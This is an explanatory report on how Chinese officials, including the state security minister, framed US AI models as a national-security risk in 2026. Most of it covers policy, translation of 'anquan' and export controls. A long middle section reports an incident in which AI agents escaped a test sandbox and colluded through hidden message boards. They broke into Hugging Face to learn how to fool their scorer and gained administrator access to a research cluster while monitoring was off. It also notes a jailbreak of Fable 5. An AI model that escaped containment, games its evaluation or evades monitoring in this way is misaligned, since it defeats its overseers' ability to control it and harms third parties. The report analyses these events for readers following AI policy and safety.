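# How China framed US AI models as a national-security risk in September 2026

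## Who speaks for China on AI security, and which US models were at issue

In September 2026 officials in Beijing made several public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). One of them, an essay published on 13 September by Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, mentioned two US models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The next day a Chinese standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and on 20 September Chinese and US officials held talks on AI in New York.

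These events raised two worries: that American models make hacking easy for anyone with access to them, and that an AI system, American or Chinese, could stop obeying the people who run it. The two are easily confused because the same companies come up in both. Judging how far Beijing itself connected them requires knowing who was speaking and with what authority.

### The Chinese bodies and their powers

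No single office speaks for China on AI. Chen's ministry, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), handles civilian intelligence and secret policing, and reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Its officers can search, question and detain people under the Counter-Espionage Law, but they have much less power over AI products. The MSS joins some security reviews that other agencies lead (its officers went into the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021), but it does not license chatbots or set the tests that developers must pass. When its minister writes about AI, he is issuing a warning that nobody has a legal duty to act on, though a Chinese company will presumably hesitate to use a foreign tool that the secret police have called dangerous.

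The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles licensing and writes binding rules. In 2023 it and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Martin notes that any AI service open to the Chinese public must now pass a government security review and register before launch. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen's essay ran in the CAC's journal, *China Cyberspace*. Publication there did not make his warning a regulation.

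The National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee (TC260) drafts technical standards, most of them voluntary. It issued Framework 3.0, though some press reports credit the CAC with the release because it guided the drafting. The framework is guidance without the force of law, but TC260 guidance can become effectively mandatory. In 2024 the committee published basic security requirements for generative AI, which included an instruction to drop any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample was illegal or harmful. These requirements were formally voluntary, but developers followed them because they showed what the CAC's reviewers would look for.

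The Ministry of Commerce makes binding rules on export controls and licences, but not on chatbot safety. It usually responds for China when the US restricts chip sales. It matters here because of the trade consultation mechanism, the negotiating channel that Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads for China opposite US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The New York talks on AI took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and promotes the country's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 statement of principles for international AI rules. Neither the initiative nor a spokesperson's remarks bind developers.

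At least two of these bodies could have imposed binding requirements in September 2026, but there was only an essay, a guidance document and a round of talks.

### National security, political security and the word *anquan*

Chen's essay places AI under what Chinese officials call the "holistic approach to national security" (总体国家安全观). Xi Jinping introduced this idea in 2014. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an earlier article by the minister that looks back on the idea's first ten years, uses a different translation of the term. The approach extends national security far beyond armies and borders to fields such as food, finance, culture, data and the deep sea. Official lists now include about twenty fields, including AI.

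Political security ranks first among these fields. In Chinese official usage, the term means the safety of Communist Party rule, the political system and the official ideology. The State Council Information Office set out this ranking in a May 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"). One heading is about keeping political security "in first place" (摆在首位). Two other headings, both in the same chapter, are about protecting the Party's hold on power and the socialist system, and about making emerging fields safe and reliable.

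AI fits under more than one of those headings. Officials think national strength depends on this emerging technology, so they treat falling behind, or losing access to foreign chips, as a security problem in itself. In the opening of Chen's essay, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the minister calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and security "the baseline requirement". AI is also a matter of political security, because chatbots produce text cheaply for millions of readers and the Party regards control over public speech as a condition of its rule. The 2023 Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power. Chen put political security first among his six AI risks, ahead of hacking.

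A Chinese official's list of AI dangers can include both a program that generates false rumours about the leadership and one that breaks into a power grid, because the official treats both as matters of AI security. Foreign readers can easily misunderstand this.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose between them. English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" mostly for problems with systems that behave badly, and "AI security" for matters involving attackers, spies and the interests of the state. The framework's English name uses "Safety", while in Cowhig's version of the essay, Chen calls for a "security barrier" for AI. Both originals use the same Chinese phrase, *rengong zhineng anquan*.

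A single text can need both "security" and "safety" to translate *anquan*. Cowhig uses "security" almost throughout, but "safe" in a stock phrase about developing AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way. The phrase goes back to Xi, who used it at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates it as "beneficial, safe and fair". The Global AI Governance Initiative uses *anquan* in both senses in consecutive sentences. In the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), governments should hold to a shared outlook on *anquan*, which can only mean security between states. In the next sentence, they should make AI technology itself more *anquan*, reliable, controllable and fair, where an engineer would probably say "safe".

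English headlines about China may therefore use AI "security" to refer to a runaway system and AI "safety" to refer to foreign hackers or dissidents. The words around *anquan* are a better guide to the meaning, especially *kekong* (可控, controllable) and *shikong* (失控, out of control).

### Loss of control and misuse

*Shikong* is the Chinese term for loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. This differs from misuse, where the system follows a person's instructions to do harm.

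An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) would be out of control if, for example, a company set it to repair code inside a sealed network and, without being asked, it got onto the internet, kept working there, and copied itself to new machines faster than the engineers could shut it down. An OpenAI model that broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 gave people a real incident to debate, but whether a break-out alone counts as loss of control depends on how quickly the operators could end it.

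Martin reports a case of misuse that Anthropic described days before Chen's essay came out. A Chinese-speaking group had used Anthropic's Claude model to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program". A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The group found several that were previously unknown in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. "Autonomous" here means that Claude worked without step-by-step instructions. People still chose the goal and wanted the results, so they remained in control throughout.

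The distinction matters because vetting users does a lot to prevent misuse but very little to stop a system that ignores its operators. A model can also raise one concern without the other. Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber alarmed people, at least at first, because of what a person could do with them.

### What Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber can do

Both are closed models, so users can't download them as they could open-weight models, and can reach them only through the developer's service.

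Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model, and attributed its cyber skills to its general ability at coding and reasoning. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering, and for many it also wrote an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

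Anthropic gave three examples of flaws, all of which the software's maintainers have since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to break into, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. The Linux case probably matters most to a security official, because combining small flaws into one serious attack used to require a rare specialist.

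The company decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven partners for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, and by then the early partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). None of the eleven is Chinese. In its April announcement, the company also listed China among the states behind cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and argued that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", so readers in Beijing could tell from public material which side the model was meant to help.

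A successor, Claude Mythos 5, followed on 9 June, but only trusted partners received it. Anthropic released the same underlying model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards. By August, three weeks before Chen's essay, Anthropic was giving more people Mythos 5's findings without giving them access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an attack.

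OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber by training a variant of GPT-5.5, its general model from April, to refuse less. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that the first limited preview, on 7 May, was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. There are three levels of access, and OpenAI showed the difference with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote one for a demonstration server but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack and used it to take over a local test machine.

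The full version of 22 June was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) has the scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

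The largest gain is on ExploitGym, the test closest to an actual attack. The May preview was already roughly level with Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Since OpenAI had aimed to add little skill in that preview, its performance should come mostly from GPT-5.5 itself, which anyone could use with the ordinary safeguards on.

GPT-5.5-Cyber remained open only to vetted cybersecurity companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). For its wider trusted-access programme, OpenAI had within a month signed up Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, but not China.

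Both companies have since released newer models. By October, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access to them. As of December 2026, the newest models for general use are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

### The US order of June 2026

Washington did cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, but only from two of them and only for eighteen days. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive. It had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department,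 as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Concern about misuse prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a developer in Beijing. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

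The US government then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, a Commerce Department letter restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organisations at first, while Anthropic worked with the government to restore access for its foreign partners.

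The order had applied to all foreigners and ended ten weeks before Chen published. The companies' own policies were the main barrier to Chinese use of these models in September. OpenAI had blocked developers in mainland China from its programming interface in July 2024, Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, and both vetted everyone who asked for the cyber models. Still, the episode had shown that Washington could cut off the rest of the world from a leading American model within hours, and Chinese officials who already complained about export controls could easily see this.

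### Dates, August to November 2026

- **August:** A warning circulates about an OpenAI model that broke out of a test.
- **21 August:** Anthropic lets Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5.
- **13 September:** *China Cyberspace* publishes Chen Yixin's essay.
- **14 September:** TC260 releases Framework 3.0 as National Cybersecurity Week opens in Jinan.
- **20 September:** Chinese and US officials hold AI talks in New York.
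- **24 September:** Donald Trump receives Xi at the White House, the visit behind ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).
- **26 September:** News outlets report that the two leaders have agreed on an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).
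- **6 October:** Anthropic opens its three-tier access programme for security professionals.
- **10 November:** Bessent says that the dialogue will cover testing methods and a direct line for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and leave their disputes over AI chips unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).
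- **19 November:** Also in Shenzhen, Trump opposes global AI rules while Xi urges the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
- **20 November:** Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

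## The August 2026 warning about an OpenAI model that broke out of a test

Chen's ministry, the MSS, had warned about an American model before his September essay. On 5 August 2026 it published a notice, *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026) ("AI starts 'making its own decisions': the Ministry of State Security issues a safety reminder"), about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that the public could use, unlike the two that Chen named. The ministry's complaint was that a model had got away from the people running it, not that someone had misused it. The notice remains the ministry's clearest statement that a US system was out of control.

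### What the ministry told the public

The notice opens with imaginary lines from a runaway AI that wants to see "the outside world" and sees rules as something to get round. The ministry tells readers that this is not a film script, then describes an event from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well a model could attack software. The testers had switched off some safety limits and put the model in a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the internet.

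According to the ministry, GPT-5.6 Sol found an unknown flaw in its test environment and got onto the internet to get a higher score. It inferred that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, probably had material related to the test. It then broke into the company's servers and reached a database that held the answers. The ministry stressed that the model did this without any human instruction, in tens of thousands of automated operations. The ministry called the episode *shikong chutao* (失控出逃), roughly "out of control and on the run".

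The ministry used the story to warn of three dangers. It called closed models "black boxes" (黑箱), because users can send them requests but cannot see how they work or what they are doing. If such a model starts attacking something, the ministry said, there may be no warning, no way to stop it and no way to find out afterwards what happened. The ministry also warned of attacks that need no human. It argued that hacking by people or fixed programs leaves recognisable traces, while an AI that learns as it goes has no fixed pattern and easily gets past ordinary defences. Finally, it said that a model can reason its way around permissions, rules and barriers between networks that block its task. If this spread to government, finance or energy, the ministry said, the consequences would be "unthinkable" (不堪设想).

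The advice that follows has surprisingly little to do with any of this. The ministry told citizens:

- not to make casual use of foreign AI tools of unknown origin;
- not to type identity numbers, bank card numbers or home addresses into AI applications;
- not to give an AI tool full access to their devices;
- to check what AI tells them about state policy, social controversies and public safety against official announcements, so that they do not help to spread rumours.

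Officials and researchers must also keep classified files, work documents and sensitive internal material out of every online AI tool. The attack would still have happened if an engineer at Hugging Face had followed all of this advice. Only the advice about access to devices is relevant to a runaway agent. The rest reflects the ministry's year-round concerns about leaked secrets, foreign software and (under political security) rumours.

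The caution about foreign tools covers only those "of unknown origin" (来源不明), so it is not a ban on ChatGPT or Claude, and the rule for officials applies to Chinese chatbots as well. The ministry may have been thinking of the grey market in "relay services", intermediaries that give Chinese users access to foreign models. It had warned about these services in June, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). Developers use them to get round OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on China, and the ministry said that this could leak their data or send it abroad without authorisation.

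### How the account compares with later investigations

The ministry gave no sources, but its account closely follows what the two companies had already published. Nothing in the notice suggests that the ministry had its own intelligence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Much fuller evidence came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published its findings and three outside researchers published theirs. Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

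The ministry got the outline right. OpenAI accepts that a model got out of a test with reduced safeguards and that no person told it to attack Hugging Face. But the ministry made two mistakes it could have avoided at the time.

The ministry blamed only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model its readers might have heard of. OpenAI (2026) had said from the start that several models were involved, including "an even more capable pre-release model", and added on 28 July that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

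The ministry's other mistake was to say that "the testing side" (测试方) had to turn to a Chinese model to help analyse the attack after American models failed. Hugging Face, the victim, made that switch, but the ministry's wording makes it sound as if OpenAI needed Chinese help to understand its own accident.

The ministry wrote about a single "examinee" (考生), but Wijk and colleagues found about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model running separately on its own task. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The researchers think the group got further than a single agent of similar ability could have, even one running for a long time. The ministry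 could not have known this in early August, and these findings make the incident more worrying than the account it published.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. One agent called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and declined to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack took off soon joined in.

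"A higher score" is a fair summary of the agents' motive. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the task demands, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks without the break-in. OpenAI, like the ministry, puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions.

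The ministry's account is most incomplete on the role of people, partly because OpenAI had not yet admitted much about it. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. In late May, staff had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some of the same kinds of cheating.

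After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the ordinary ChatGPT. This weakens the ministry's claim that a model may break through human limits at any time, because at least some limits work well when someone turns them on.

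These reports have weaknesses. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They couldn't question the prototype, and because there was so much text, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of it. Their review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of the company's failings comes from the company itself.

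### Was it loss of control?

The agents clearly acted outside OpenAI's limits. It is less clear whether OpenAI could reliably stop or correct them. In its first attempt, in early July, it wiped the message board and closed a known loophole, but the agents built another board within days. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and later deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

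For more than a week, then, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. *Shikong* seems a fair word for that week, but not if it is taken to mean that nobody could switch the model off, as some readers will have imagined. OpenAI is more guarded and calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

Other American companies had similar accidents. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's models also escaped testing and hacked companies. CNN in August and The Indian Express in September reported similar disclosures by Meta and Google. In a British government test that began on 25 July, there were 19 cases of models going beyond what the testers had allowed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of these cases and another laboratory's models for the rest.

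The MSS did not discuss whether a Chinese model had ever done the same. It based its notice on two American companies' public accounts of an embarrassing incident, and would have had nothing to write about if they had kept quiet.

### Are closed models the more dangerous kind?

The ministry's "black box" warning is specifically about closed models, and the Chinese model in its story is open-weight. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, which it used through their developers' services. These were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). They refused much of the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender studying attack code from an attacker who wanted to use it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents helped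 it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Using GLM-5.2 also meant that no stolen passwords or other data from the attack left its systems.

That is a real advantage, and it matters more to a Chinese company than to an American one. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, which should make refusals less of a problem next time, but it is unlikely to admit a Chinese company. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, said the main lesson was that companies in fields such as finance and healthcare need models they can run and control themselves, rather than that Chinese models beat American ones. His remarks appear in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which also describes state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoting hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help.

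The ministry credited the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only with tracing what had happened, while some headlines credited it with stopping the attack. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model had helped to contain the attack "very quickly". But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reviewed both August reports, found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack.

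None of this shows that closed models are more likely to escape control. The ministry is right that users cannot see inside a closed model, but OpenAI ran this test itself and had the models' parameters, logs and written reasoning. It did not look at them in time. A laboratory that tested an open-weight model with its monitors off could have the same accident. Downloading a model also does not make it transparent, because researchers can only partly interpret its billions of parameters. The ministry's worry that nobody could investigate afterwards was too pessimistic, since Wijk and colleagues obtained about 1,300 transcripts. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and it is reasonable for a foreign government to dislike that.

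If the concern is misuse, open-weight models look worse, because anyone who downloads one can alter it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 that found removing the safeguards is quick and easy. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a model with hacking skills like GPT-5.6 Sol's will be free to download within months of the break-in, and people will be able to use it without safeguards. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, though it sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the argument.

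A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype, and Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once, but Z.ai can do neither with the copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers. Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

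So the ministry's comparison is sound on one point, that users who depend on a closed model also depend on its developer's rules. The risk of losing control depends much more on how carefully someone runs the system. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) similarly warns American officials against sorting models into good and bad by country. A US ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that Hugging Face ended up using, though Sherman accepts that such models could contain hidden backdoors.

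The ministry's preference for open models also suits Chinese industrial policy. Beijing promotes open source as its alternative to the American approach, and state media present it as an answer to a US-led "AI Iron Curtain", according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). But other parts of the government may have doubts. Less than two weeks before the notice, Uren wrote that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. He doubted that Beijing would be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove.

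## What Chen Yixin wrote about US models on 13 September

Chen's essay appeared less than six weeks after his ministry's notice about GPT-5.6 Sol. It is mostly about how China should develop AI, what could go wrong and what officials should do about it. In one sentence, Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has become easier. He does not, in that sentence, accuse anyone of using them against China or describe either model as out of control.

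### From Xi's instructions to six risks

Chen follows the order senior Chinese officials usually use in such articles, with the leader's instructions first, then the dangers, then the tasks. In his opening paragraph, he quotes Xi on keeping "the initiative" in the development and governance of AI. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance") presents the essay as part of the national-security reforms in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030).

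Chen then makes eight points, all based on Xi's statements since 2012. The first few are general industrial policy. In Cowhig's translation, Chen begins by saying that AI drives progress in other fields, so the state should treat it as a strategic industry. The state is to do this by mobilising resources across the country, relying on its own technology and concentrating on practical uses. He adds that AI should meet people's hopes for a better life and help with problems in education and healthcare.

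The six risks sound much more like a security minister. The financial news site JRJ (2026) reprinted them under a headline about "six major risks and challenges" (六大风险挑战):

| Subject | What AI does, in Chen's words | Whom or what Chen holds responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Systemically affects" the political environment | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | "Disruptively upgrades" cyber offence and defence | "Some countries and organisations" |
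| Espionage and leaks | "Amplifies on a large scale" the theft and leaking of secrets | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users, insecure AI agents |
| Technology controls | "Monopolistically worsens" uneven development | "The countries concerned" |
| Social governance | "Structurally impacts" how officials govern society | Opaque algorithms, bad data, outdated laws |
| Warfare | "Fundamentally transforms" military conflict | Whoever has the better algorithms |

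In Chinese, all six headings put a strong modifier before a verb, so the phrase "disruptively upgrades" is partly a matter of style, though foreign readers may take it as a sign of special alarm about the American models.

On political security, Chen writes that China's enemies use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated fake accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply. He calls this "cognitive warfare" (认知战), an attack on what people believe. To show how widely AI is used, he reports that by June 2026 Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users and processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, the length of one or two long novels. Nobody reads that much, so most of the traffic presumably comes from businesses and automated tools, and the total is a poor measure of how much propaganda people see.

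On espionage, Chen writes that foreign agencies collect state data, commercial secrets and private information by using AI to crawl websites, search through data and build profiles of people. He also writes that Chinese users send sensitive material abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. He warns about "lobster" (龙虾), the Chinese nickname for the open-source agent OpenClaw, which became very popular in the first half of 2026. He says outsiders could take over its access to a user's device, and it could leak the user's data. Chen sees "structural problems" in open-source tools, whereas in August the ministry had presented closed models as the ones to worry about.

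Chen mentions closed products when he discusses technology controls, and his complaint there is commercial. He accuses "the countries concerned", plainly meaning the United States, of using their lead in theory, model design and computing power to hold others back in the name of "safeguarding national security", a phrase he puts in quotation marks. He says they do this through entity lists (official blacklists of foreign companies), export restrictions, control of industry standards and "closed-source ecosystems". His own essay also stretches national security to cover industry and technology, though he does not acknowledge the similarity.

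Chen complains about restricted access to foreign technology and also warns people about foreign AI products. These positions are compatible if he wants Chinese companies to be able to buy advanced chips and equipment but doesn't want Chinese officials entering secrets into US chatbots. Still, a government that expects the restrictions to continue has good reason to build its own products.

Chen's concerns about social governance would be familiar to regulators in Brussels or California. He writes that opaque algorithms and corrupted data may amplify existing prejudice, that companies may misuse personal information, and that it may be hard to decide who is responsible for automated decisions. He also admits that China's laws, ethical principles and institutions often lag behind the technology.

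Chen's example of AI in warfare is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He writes that AI helped to combine intelligence, support decisions, recognise targets and shape opinion, and that it is moving from a supporting role to a "key role". Whoever can see, judge and strike more precisely with algorithms, he writes, will hold the initiative on the battlefield. The passage reads at least as much like an argument for buying such systems as a warning against them.

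Chen's remedies include a supervision platform, security reviews, domestic chips and software, and new laws. He also calls for international rules. Most of these address a risk on his list. Domestic chips would reduce the damage from export controls, security reviews could catch products that leak data, and new laws would fill the gaps he admits to. His ministry could do little of this by itself, since other agencies lead the reviews and the legislature passes the laws. The essay therefore makes most sense as a set of priorities for the rest of the government.

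### The sentence that names the two models

Chen gives each model a Chinese name with the English in brackets. Mythos becomes *Shenhua* (神话, "myth") and GPT-5.5-Cyber becomes *Saibo* (赛博, a transliteration of "cyber"). He says "US technology companies" launched them recently and does not name Anthropic or OpenAI.

Chen introduces the two models with the construction *yi … wei biaozhi* (以……为标志), "with … as the marker", which Chinese writers use to date the start of a period by a well-known event. He then turns to AI technology in general, which he says is making people much more efficient at finding vulnerabilities and developing malicious software, and raising the level of "weaponisation" (武器化). Here that word most naturally means turning a flaw into a working attack. He concludes that cyber conflict has entered a new stage, which he sums up as "industrialised vulnerabilities, fully automated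 attack and defence, AI against AI".

Chen turns to human attackers only after this. He writes that "some countries and organisations" can now find flaws quickly and in bulk, link them automatically into a route of attack and carry out complex hacking tasks. He says this greatly reduces the skill and money an attack requires, and so poses serious risks to China's "critical information infrastructure" (关键信息基础设施). Chinese law uses this term for networks in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure would badly harm the country.

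Chen mentions "some countries" just after two American products, so readers will naturally think of the United States, and he probably intended that. But his words would apply equally to a criminal gang or to any other government with a comparable model. He also writes about what these actors are able to do, and his word for the danger to infrastructure, *yinhuan* (隐患), means a hidden hazard that may cause harm later.

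Chen is much less careful about espionage, stating as fact that foreign agencies are now collecting Chinese data on a grand scale. So he was willing to accuse foreigners of hostile acts in this essay, and could have written a paragraph earlier that someone had attacked China with Mythos. He did not, perhaps because the ministry had no such case, or had one and kept it secret.

Stan summarised the passage as naming the two models "as a risk to Chinese infrastructure". That is fair if readers take "risk" to mean a possibility, but it is slightly more direct than the Chinese. Chen wrote that the two models mark a change in the technology, and he attributed the danger to unnamed countries and organisations.

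### Did Chen call US models a loss-of-control risk?

Chen did not use the term *shikong* ("out of control") anywhere in the six risks he listed, including the sentence about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He also did not mention GPT-5.6 Sol, which his own ministry had described in August as out of control and on the run.

Chen might have expressed the idea in other words, and a few of his phrases come close:

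- **"Fully automated attack and defence" (攻防全自动)** describes hacking that needs no person at each step. An attacker who starts an automated program and gets the result he wanted has not lost control of it.
- **"AI against AI" (AI对AI)** means that both sides in a cyber conflict use AI. Chen does not suggest that either side's system has turned on its owner.
- **"Remotely manipulated" (被远程操控)**, in the passage about the lobster agent, means that an outsider has taken over the tool. The user has lost control of it, but another person has gained it.
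- **"Black box" (黑箱)** appeared in the August notice as a reason to fear closed models that might start attacking without warning. In September Chen applies it to algorithms in general, and the harm he has in mind is social prejudice.
- **"Automatic decisions by systems" (系统自动决策)** create a problem of legal responsibility, because it is unclear whom to blame for a bad decision. Chen does not write that the system has exceeded its instructions.

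The last two come closest, but both are in the passage on social governance, which is separate from his discussion of the American models. With some effort, a reader could argue that a system is already partly out of control if nobody understands it, nobody is responsible for its decisions, and the law can't keep up with it. That worry is reasonable, but it would apply as much to a Chinese bank's lending software as to Claude.

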